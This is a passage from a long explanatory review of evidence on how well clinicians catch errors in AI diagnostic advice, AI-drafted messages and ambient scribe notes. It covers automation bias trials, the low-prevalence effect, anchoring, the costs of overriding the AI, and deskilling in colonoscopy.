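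One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think for themselves, and people often propose it as the solution to automation bias. Answering first didn't improve the physicians' performance. In the last block, the group that answered first was right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

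The study had 48 participants and one task, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence that clinics shouldn't assume it helps. Answering first can protect the patient only if the doctor can get the case right on her own, and 38% of these physicians were still in training. She also has to keep her correct answer after seeing that the AI disagrees.

The study has other limits. It tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and the researchers call the study initial evidence. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most real software does. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, but this experiment can't confirm that.

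### Drafts that doctors edit and send

Unlike a doctor classifying a heart sound, who still has to name an answer, a doctor reviewing an AI's draft only has to send it. She is in much the same position as the doctor with the renewal button.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages. They could edit each draft before sending it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth told the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, about stomach viruses.

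The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would correct four flawed AI drafts. On average, a physician missed two thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error. One draft missed ketoacidosis in a child with textbook signs of it, and only five physicians caught the mistake.

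A detection rate of one third is just below the break-even rate in the invented renewal clinic. The same rate would do more good in the simulation, where 22% of the drafts were wrong.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each flawed draft without editing it. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each flawed draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those edited drafts as checked.

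Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. They had just sent many unsafe ones, so their confidence can't have come from checking the drafts well. But nobody wrote replies without a draft, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own. Twenty physicians and four errors are also too few to tell which kinds of error are hardest to catch.

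Junior clinicians did worse in a September 2026 study that Ashoo describes. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations (invented or false statements) in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Their detection rate was no better when more was at stake for the patient. The encounters were simulated, and the result may not hold for experienced doctors. The figure is still worrying, because junior doctors see many patients and have the least knowledge with which to check a fluent answer.

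### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

Doctors also see what happens to their patients after treatment, which gives them evidence that doesn't come from the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would learn from this evidence. In two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the AI's label, chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

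The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

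| | Drug works equally for all | Drug works for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Believing the labels would have harmed patients differently in the two experiments. In the first, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients for no good reason. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most patients with the favourable label and came to believe it worked.

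Following the AI also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three untreated, too few to judge what the drug added. The physicians had a fair comparison for the "barely sensitive" patients in the second experiment, where the average physician treated 11 and left 19 untreated. About 70% of each group recovered, but the physicians still rated the drug at 47.

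In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. A physician's stated trust in the AI did not predict how differently she treated the two groups of patients. A hospital that surveys its doctors' attitudes to AI may therefore learn little about whether they will follow it when it is wrong.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to consult and could only give the drug or withhold it. They also had no reason to think that the AI was experimental. Doctors normally do well to follow established classifications, so some of this deference may have been sensible. But this justifies their treatment choices better than their ratings of the drug's effect. By the time they gave those ratings, they had seen whether each of 60 patients recovered and could have worked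 out the effect from the results. Another reason for caution is that the participants came from an online recruitment platform and reported their own profession.

### Endoscopists who kept their own answers

Clinicians handle AI errors better when they have already reached the right answer themselves. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists had to say whether each video showed early cancer or precancerous tissue, both with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

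The AI was wrong in 154 of the 1,034 judgments analyzed. In 70 of these, the endoscopist had initially been right, and she kept the right answer 50 times (71%), the best performance against a wrong AI in any of these experiments. In the other 84, the endoscopist had initially been wrong, and she switched to the right answer only five times. Overall, 55 of the AI's 154 errors ended in a right answer, a detection rate of 36%.

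Rejecting good advice caused more errors than accepting bad advice. The AI was right in 880 judgments, and the endoscopists still gave the wrong answer in 165 of them, mostly by keeping a wrong answer that they had started with. Here is how the error rates compare:

- Endoscopists without the AI: 31%
- Endoscopists with the AI: 26%
- The AI alone: 15%

The endoscopists did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. They overrode the AI 165 times when it was right, and it made only 154 errors, so even catching every error would have left them with more wrong answers than the AI alone. Four of the 22 endoscopists were experts in the condition. They were more likely than the others to abandon a right answer when the AI agreed with it, though this happened only 11 times across both groups. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI,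 beyond that its answer "did not feel right".

These figures come from videos the researchers selected, about half of which showed early cancer or precancerous tissue. Such cases are much rarer in ordinary practice, so the AI's error rate would differ, as would the number of times endoscopists corrected its mistakes relative to the number of times they overruled it when it was right. The endoscopists also couldn't move the camera for a better look, as they could with a patient.

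### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias. If they are right, these experiments may measure the effect of bad advice in general more than any effect specific to machines.

Whether an experiment can answer the objection depends on what it compares:

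| Experiment | AI outputs that were wrong | Share of these that clinicians got right | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | 20% to 45.5%, by experience | Right suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues, vignettes | 3 of 6 | About 62% (estimated) | Right recommendations |
| Heart sounds, last block | All | About 58% | Earlier blocks, with a better AI |
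| Biro and colleagues, draft messages | 4 of 18 | About 33% | None |
| Roser and colleagues, endoscopy videos | 154 of 1,034 | 36% | The same endoscopists without AI |

None of these studies tested the same wrong advice coming from a person. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, both groups got their advice from ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap measures the difference between good and bad advice. Part of that gap may exist because good advice raised one group's scores above what the doctors would have managed alone, in which case the bad advice did less harm than 14 points suggests. The trial had no group without AI, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap came from help and how much from harm.

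A cleaner experiment would give doctors the same vignettes and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get no advice, the second would get wrong advice attributed to an experienced colleague, and the third would get the same words attributed to an AI. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would show how much wrong information misleads doctors. Any further drop in accuracy in the third group would be automation bias in the strict sense. The researchers would also need to include correct advice under both labels, to distinguish doctors who notice a colleague's errors from those who ignore colleagues' advice altogether.

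*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes a simple version of this comparison with lay people. In its second experiment, 46 participants judged whether X-rays showed a fracture. A line above each image gave advice from an AI or from radiologists, such as "AI: Fractured" or "Radiologists: Not Fractured", and the advice was correct 60% of the time. The researchers expected participants to value the radiologists' advice more. If doctors valued their colleagues' advice more than an AI's, wrong advice from an AI would do less damage than wrong advice from a colleague. Testing this would require a trial with doctors and full LLM answers, since a short label has none of the reasoning that makes a wrong diagnosis persuasive.

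Earlier work by Vinas and colleagues gives the objection some support. In 2025 they ran the same drug task with anonymous internet users and didn't explicitly describe the labels as the work of an AI. Those participants also followed the wrong labels and misjudged the drug. The labels alone seem enough to mislead people. But these participants weren't doctors, so comparing the two studies can't show whether naming an AI makes the effect stronger.

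Doctors might also have made the same mistakes without advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested this more directly in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but in randomly selected cases the doctor couldn't see its suggestions.

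When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where she could see it and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. So about two thirds of the agreement would probably have happened even if she hadn't seen the suggestion. Seeing it may explain the other 17 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09).

It makes sense that the doctor and the AI would be wrong in the same cases, because the AI's only input was the conversation between doctor and patient. If the doctor didn't ask about a symptom, both lacked that information. Errors also overlapped in the endoscopy results, where the endoscopists had initially been wrong in 55% of the cases the AI got wrong, but in only 27% of those it got right. The reviewer is often least able to help with cases that are hard for the software, because they are hard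 for her too.

The assistant improved the doctors' results overall. The doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the AI and 62.3% without it. The gain could be smaller in a normal clinic, because the cases were deliberately difficult and the doctors without the AI had no other diagnostic aids. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

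The objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu is therefore a good reason to be careful with the term "automation bias", but it does little to show that clinician review is an effective safeguard. If a doctor approves a wrong prescription renewal, the patient gets the wrong drug whether the doctor deferred to the machine, would have believed a colleague just as readily or would have made the same mistake alone. The cause matters more for fixing the problem, because warning doctors about AI won't help much in cases they would have got wrong without it.

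### From vignettes to clinics

A vignette has a known right answer, and researchers can decide at random who sees the wrong advice, so they can show that the advice caused the extra mistakes. That is very hard to establish in a clinic, where nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. But a clinic can't learn its own detection rate from a vignette.

Reviewers probably had an easier time catching errors in the experiments than they would in a clinic. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, while the renewal doctor with sixty requests and an hour has one minute for each. Participants also knew that they were in a study. The AI was wrong far more often than a hospital should tolerate, in 15% to 50% of cases even without counting the broken heart-sound AI. Its frequent errors may have kept the reviewers unusually alert, as frequent seeded errors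 might.

The clinicians in these experiments could generally see the evidence themselves. The radiologists could look at the mammogram, and the primary care physicians could read the patient's message. A doctor who sees only the chatbot's summary would probably catch a smaller share of the errors than these clinicians did.

Real clinics also have protections that experiments leave out. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day to see whether the symptoms change, and she may already know the patient well. A pharmacist or nurse may catch what she misses, and a patient who doesn't get better may come back. Doctors may also take less care with imaginary cases in a study than with real patients.

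The choice of errors also matters, because a misspelled drug name tests something different from a missed blood clot. Ashoo describes a little-studied kind of error in which an AI cites several sources correctly but combines them into a wrong conclusion. A physician who checked only the citations would miss it.

The results of one trial in working clinics are more hopeful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who didn't. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, the two sets should have differed. But a classifier could tell them apart only slightly better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt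 what the chatbot wrote.

The comparison is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying. It is much weaker evidence about whether the doctors caught errors, because the researchers compared whole sets of notes and did not count how many wrong statements got through. If the chatbot was wrong in one case in fifty and the doctor accepted the mistake each time, the two sets would still look almost the same. These doctors also held their own consultations, so they could ask the patient about anything that seemed doubtful in the chatbot's account.

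## Why do trained and willing reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers miss some errors for reasons other than carelessness. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of AI training and more than ten minutes for each case, and wrong AI advice still lowered their scores. A reviewer may also miss an error because she never sees the evidence for it, because errors have become rare, or because rejecting the AI's answer is harder for her than accepting it. Training helps with some of these causes but does little about others.

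### Evidence the reviewer never sees

A reviewer who sees only what the AI gathered has no way to find what it left out. Atiku and colleagues treat this as one form of "oversight asymmetry", in which a particular person has to check and correct an AI's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it effectively. To diagnose it, they compare the reviewer's responsibility and the difficulty of the checking with the information, time and authority she has. The shortfall has to stop her from finding a problem or doing anything about it, so a complaint about workload or an AI error isn't enough by itself.

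Their test case is the discharge of newborn babies from hospital, because information about a baby is spread across nurses, doctors, parents and several sets of notes. One parent on Reddit described a doctor who wanted to remove a baby's feeding tube. The nurses, who had been watching the baby feed, got the removal delayed by a day. In another thread, a rehabilitation clinician had received an AI-written discharge summary for an adult. It listed the drugs but not the reasons for them, and didn't mention whether the patient had ever had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the anticonvulsant.

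Atiku and colleagues ask what would happen if a summary of the second kind described a patient of the first kind. The details that follow are invented. A nurse notices on Tuesday that the baby tires halfway through each feed. She tells the doctor, who writes only "tube to stay until Wednesday". On Wednesday the tube comes out. The AI reads the notes and writes in its draft summary that the tube was removed on Wednesday and that the baby is feeding by mouth and ready for discharge. A second doctor checks each statement against the notes, finds them all true and approves the summary. The parents go home not knowing to watch for tiredness during feeds.

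More careful reading would not have helped the second doctor, and links to the source notes wouldn't have helped much, because nobody had written down why the tube stayed in. The doctor would have had to ask the nurse or the parents. Several clinicians in the Reddit threads did say that links to the source notes were what made an AI summary useful. One clinician, who always checked the summaries and added what was missing, estimated that the tool at least halved the time the work took.

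Training could teach her to look for the reason behind every change of plan. She might then notice that the notes don't explain the extra day, and phone the ward. This works when the notes show that something is missing. If the first doctor had written nothing on Tuesday, she would have had no reason to phone, just as the renewal doctor, who read "no new medicines", had no reason to ask about spironolactone.

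Nobody knows how often this happens with real AI summaries. The account of missing reasons comes mainly from one Reddit thread, and the neonatal example is hypothetical. Neither is needed for the argument that a reviewer can't check a fact she has no access to.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

People are more likely to miss something they rarely find, even when the evidence is on the screen. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same low-prevalence effect with mammograms, skin lesions and X-rays of luggage.

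A better AI could therefore make its reviewer worse at catching errors. If Wolfe's figures applied to 1,000 AI outputs, a reviewer would miss 35 of the 500 errors from an AI that was wrong half the time, and 3 of the 10 errors from an AI that was wrong 1% of the time. Patients would be far safer with the second AI because it makes fewer errors, even though the reviewer would miss a larger share of them.

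*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. It separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting one. Sensitivity showed no consistent change, but the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. People could still tell targets from everything else, but they had become more reluctant to report them.

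The reviewer in the invented renewal clinic catches 60% of errors (d) and wrongly overrides 2% of correct answers (f). Under the same model, her sensitivity is z(d) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. That gives 0.25 + 2.05, or about 2.3. If errors become rare and she raises her criterion until she wrongly overrides only 0.5% of correct answers, her detection rate falls to about 39%, assuming her sensitivity stays at 2.3.

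With an AI that makes 10 errors in 1,000 renewals, the change looks like this:

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old criterion | 6 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Higher criterion | 4 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

It makes sense to require more evidence when nearly every suspicion turns out to be a false alarm, and the higher criterion more than halves her wrong renewals. But she also misses two more of the AI's own errors. One of those could be a dangerous drug combination, while most of the 15 false overrides she avoids would have made somebody wait a day.

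Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Those bursts also produced more false alarms, as one would expect if they lowered the threshold for reporting a target. Such practice can probably move a reviewer's threshold for a while, but it doesn't make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

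The effect may be smaller in clinics than in laboratories. It was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, and in some recent experiments, on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, it appeared only with such feedback. A doctor who approves a wrong renewal may never learn of the mistake. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, a possible sign that journals published striking results and not dull ones. All of this research used images. Reading a paragraph about a patient's medicines is a different task, though it would be surprising if rarity made no difference to it.

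### Attention during uneventful work

Reluctance to report may not be the whole explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. The two explanations are hard to separate because people who have stopped paying attention will usually answer "nothing there", which partly resembles a higher criterion for reporting a target in the data.

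AHRQ uses the term "vigilance decrement" for the way people become less watchful over time when a system rarely fails. The renewal doctor might open twenty transcripts one morning and find nothing wrong, so that opening the twenty-first feels like a waste of time. By the afternoon she is reading only the recommendation and the patient's name, and she may not have noticed the change.

Aviation has had this problem for decades. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by clinicians and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle, which adjusts engine thrust to control speed, and didn't realise they had set it up wrongly. They also relied on the automation to monitor the speed. The plane became too slow to keep flying and crashed, killing several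 passengers.

Airlines deal with this through procedures rather than by telling pilots to concentrate. Ong and colleagues give the example of requiring pilots to measure and record the altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals, and to compare them with figures calculated before the flight. The pilot's measurements could differ from the plan, whereas a doctor who only presses "approve" records nothing to compare with the AI's output.

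Pilots also train for failures. The European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years, and Ong and colleagues want similar training for clinicians, with exercises in which the AI makes mistakes. That would probably help a doctor recognise a failure and take over. It is less likely to keep the doctor attentive during long periods when nothing goes wrong. The airline industry had been training crews for automation for years when the Asiana crash happened.

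The comparison with aviation has limits, some of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients vary more than aircraft of one type do, and airlines have stronger central safety bodies than hospitals. The renewal doctor's work is also less passive than watching one continuous flight, as long as she really makes each of her sixty decisions. But her job is harder in another way, because an LLM that leaves out a medicine usually gives no warning. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and older aviation automation could alert the crew when it reached them.

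### A finished and well-written answer

The renewal doctor reads the AI's recommendation before she has thought about the patient. She starts from "renew, 90 days" and reads on to see whether anything is wrong with it. On her own, she might have begun by asking what could make lisinopril unsafe for this woman, and then considered her potassium and other drugs that raise it. This is anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgments towards it.

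AHRQ describes two mental habits that would make a reviewer more likely to accept the AI's answer. People find it hard to think past an obvious solution, so a plausible answer from the AI makes them less likely to consider others. They also examine an answer less closely when it matches what they already believed. Most renewals are fine, so the doctor expected to read "renew".

Good prose could make errors even harder to notice. The rehabilitation clinician described the AI's discharge summary as well written but uninformative. When a colleague's hurried note has a blank after "reason for dose", the reader can see what to ask about, but a smooth paragraph can hide the same gap. Atiku and colleagues suggest that fluent text makes checking seem less necessary. The AI's explanations aren't a dependable remedy. Ong and colleagues warn that an LLM's stated reasons may not reflect valid reasoning,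 and that overly detailed explanations can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

Physicians who review a draft instead of writing the note can also lose a check on their own reasoning. A physician in one of the Reddit threads gave up on AI scribes partly because writing the note was when they organised and tested their thinking. Editing somebody else's paragraph may not help a physician do this as well.

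The trials in which AI gave clinicians wrong advice are the best evidence that a finished answer can mislead a clinician who has the facts in front of her. None of them compared a polished wrong answer with a clumsy one, so a separate effect of fluency is plausible but unproven. Training may not stop clinicians from being misled, because even a doctor who understands anchoring will read the recommendation first if it is at the top of the screen.

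### When rejecting costs more than accepting

Sometimes the reviewer notices the error and approves it anyway. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless when an AI suspects cancer. The endocrinologist has a reason to accept the AI's advice, because overruling it brings paperwork and possible liability, but accepting it could mean unnecessary and perhaps harmful care for the patient.

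Imagine 100 such disagreements in which the doctor is right 98 times. If she always overrides the AI, 98 patients avoid an unnecessary needle biopsy of the neck, but two learn late that they have cancer. If she always accepts its advice, those two learn promptly, but the other 98 have a biopsy they didn't need. Which policy is better for patients depends on how much harm a biopsy does compared with a delayed diagnosis, and two cancers in 100 might well justify the biopsies.

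The doctor's own risks are more lopsided. Each of the two late diagnoses could lead to a complaint, and the record would show that she overruled the AI when it was right. The 98 unnecessary biopsies will probably lead to none, because each followed a warning. She would feel much the same pressure if overruling the AI were right 9,998 times in 10,000, even though the case for a biopsy would then be far weaker. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, similarly says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that an expert who imagines having to defend overruling an AI could see agreement as the less risky choice.

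Rejecting a renewal carries less legal risk but still takes time. Suppose a doctor has an hour to review sixty renewals and needs eight minutes to reject one, because she has to phone the patient, order a test and write a note. Rejecting three protects those patients but leaves her 36 minutes for the other 57, or about 38 seconds each, so she checks them less carefully. Knowing this, she may start to reject only the renewals that worry her most.

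Reviewers need the authority to act on the problems they find, as well as the time to find them. Atiku and colleagues report an account of a newborn's discharge that nurses and doctors considered unsafe. No AI was involved. Every nurse declined to sign the paperwork, but another department approved the discharge, the nurse manager completed the forms and the baby went home.

This evidence consists of a scenario, an expert's remark and an anonymous post, and none of it measures how often clinicians approve answers they believe are wrong. The experiments can't measure that either, because disagreeing with the AI in them took almost no effort and had almost no consequences. The endoscopists who watched videos, for example, rejected plenty of correct advice. Doctors who have to write a justification and call a patient might override the AI less often, so experiments may overstate how readily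 clinicians correct it at work. Training doesn't help a doctor who already knows the answer is wrong. A clinic would have to make it quicker to reject an answer and stop leaving the consequences to one doctor.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be good at the task, and they may get worse at it if the AI usually does it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

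The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

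One possible explanation is that doctors who are used to the AI's markings search less actively. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. That habit might persist when the AI is off.

But the centres also became busier. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the busier schedule could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

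The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, so their high early rates may have been partly due to chance.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI. That was more than they found without AI in the same months but less than before the AI arrived, though the drop from before was not statistically significant. Either the doctors' searching had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the workload, lowered detection both with and without AI.

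In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may be shifting their skill to other parts of the job. If the AI reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

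A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

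| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a moderate fall, from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

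Both studies may be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That doesn't help a clinic that reviews AI outputs every day, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, keep using the AI. But neither study measured how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in the Polish study.

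Loss of skill is the cause that practice is most likely to fix. Ong and colleagues write that skill loss in aviation proved predictable and reversible, and that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Hospitals would first need to know whose skills had declined. Few of them test clinicians after their specialty exams, though Britain's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images.

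Practice can restore a skill only if the doctor once had it. A trainee who has always read the chatbot's interviews may never learn which questions prompt a patient to mention a forgotten water pill. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals might keep AI tools from trainees until they have reached basic competence without them.

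## What does review look like in everyday practice?

Records of everyday work mostly show what clinicians changed, what they left unchanged and how long they took. These are indirect signs of checking, and some are easy to misread.

Some of the most detailed records of everyday review come from the use of ambient scribes. Scribes are also a fairly favourable case for review, because the doctor who reviews the note took part in the conversation.

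### Errors in scribes' drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 clinic notes. They assessed 356 of their own drafts for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). The physicians found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have written, and 11.5% contained a hallucination. In 9.3%, the scribe had garbled or misattributed something people really said, for example by recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

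Most of the errors were mild, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician rated 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 scale of possible harm. One included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Another left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. If the same rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained an error this serious.

These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed. A doctor can see an invented instruction on the page, but she will notice an omission only if she remembers what is missing. Half of the assessments began more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. The physicians were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer drafts than the researchers had requested.

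Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided relying on memory by comparing notes with transcripts. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. None were live visits; some were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote others. AI models searched the 565 notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. The researchers found that 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that the panel did not refute. A physician on the research team examined 21 of these findings and agreed that 20 were errors.

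Two of the three scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible. The note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues re-examined a sample of notes under different standards and found errors in 28% to 97% of them. A hospital therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates unless it knows that both used the same standard. The two studies did find similar omission rates, though, with omissions in 15.4% of notes in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% at UC Davis.

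Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison in which a scribe vendor reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes of the same visits. Some errors in AI notes might have occurred anyway, but the difference of 11 percentage points still leaves reviewers with extra errors to find.

### What clinicians change

At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average, and another changed 69.3%.

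A careful reviewer could have left many notes unedited, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. The unedited notes are therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The number of words changed is also a poor guide to safety. Deleting the false instruction about aspirin might change ten words in a note of several hundred, while a doctor who dislikes the scribe's style could rewrite half the note without checking any doses.

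Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the AI drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30%, medicines in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, with some passages in more than one group. One edit changed the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. Others changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, or corrected which side of the body a problem was on.

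Edits like these are good evidence that some clinicians compare drafts with what they know. They can't show how often clinicians do this, because the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. The researchers also didn't check whether the final notes were correct.

Clinicians also make the scribe's wording less certain. They changed "due to" to "likely due to", and in one note a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, became a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found the same tendency in a separate comparison of drafts and final notes, where replacement edits added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them. This matters because a guess recorded as a diagnosis can affect how the next doctor treats the patient.

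Many edits have little to do with errors. In Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians at the same health system explained why they changed drafts. The number who mentioned each reason was:

- A more professional or readable note: 26
- Billing, legal protection and matching certainty to the evidence: 25
- Detail that their specialty needs: 25
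- Accuracy of the record: 17

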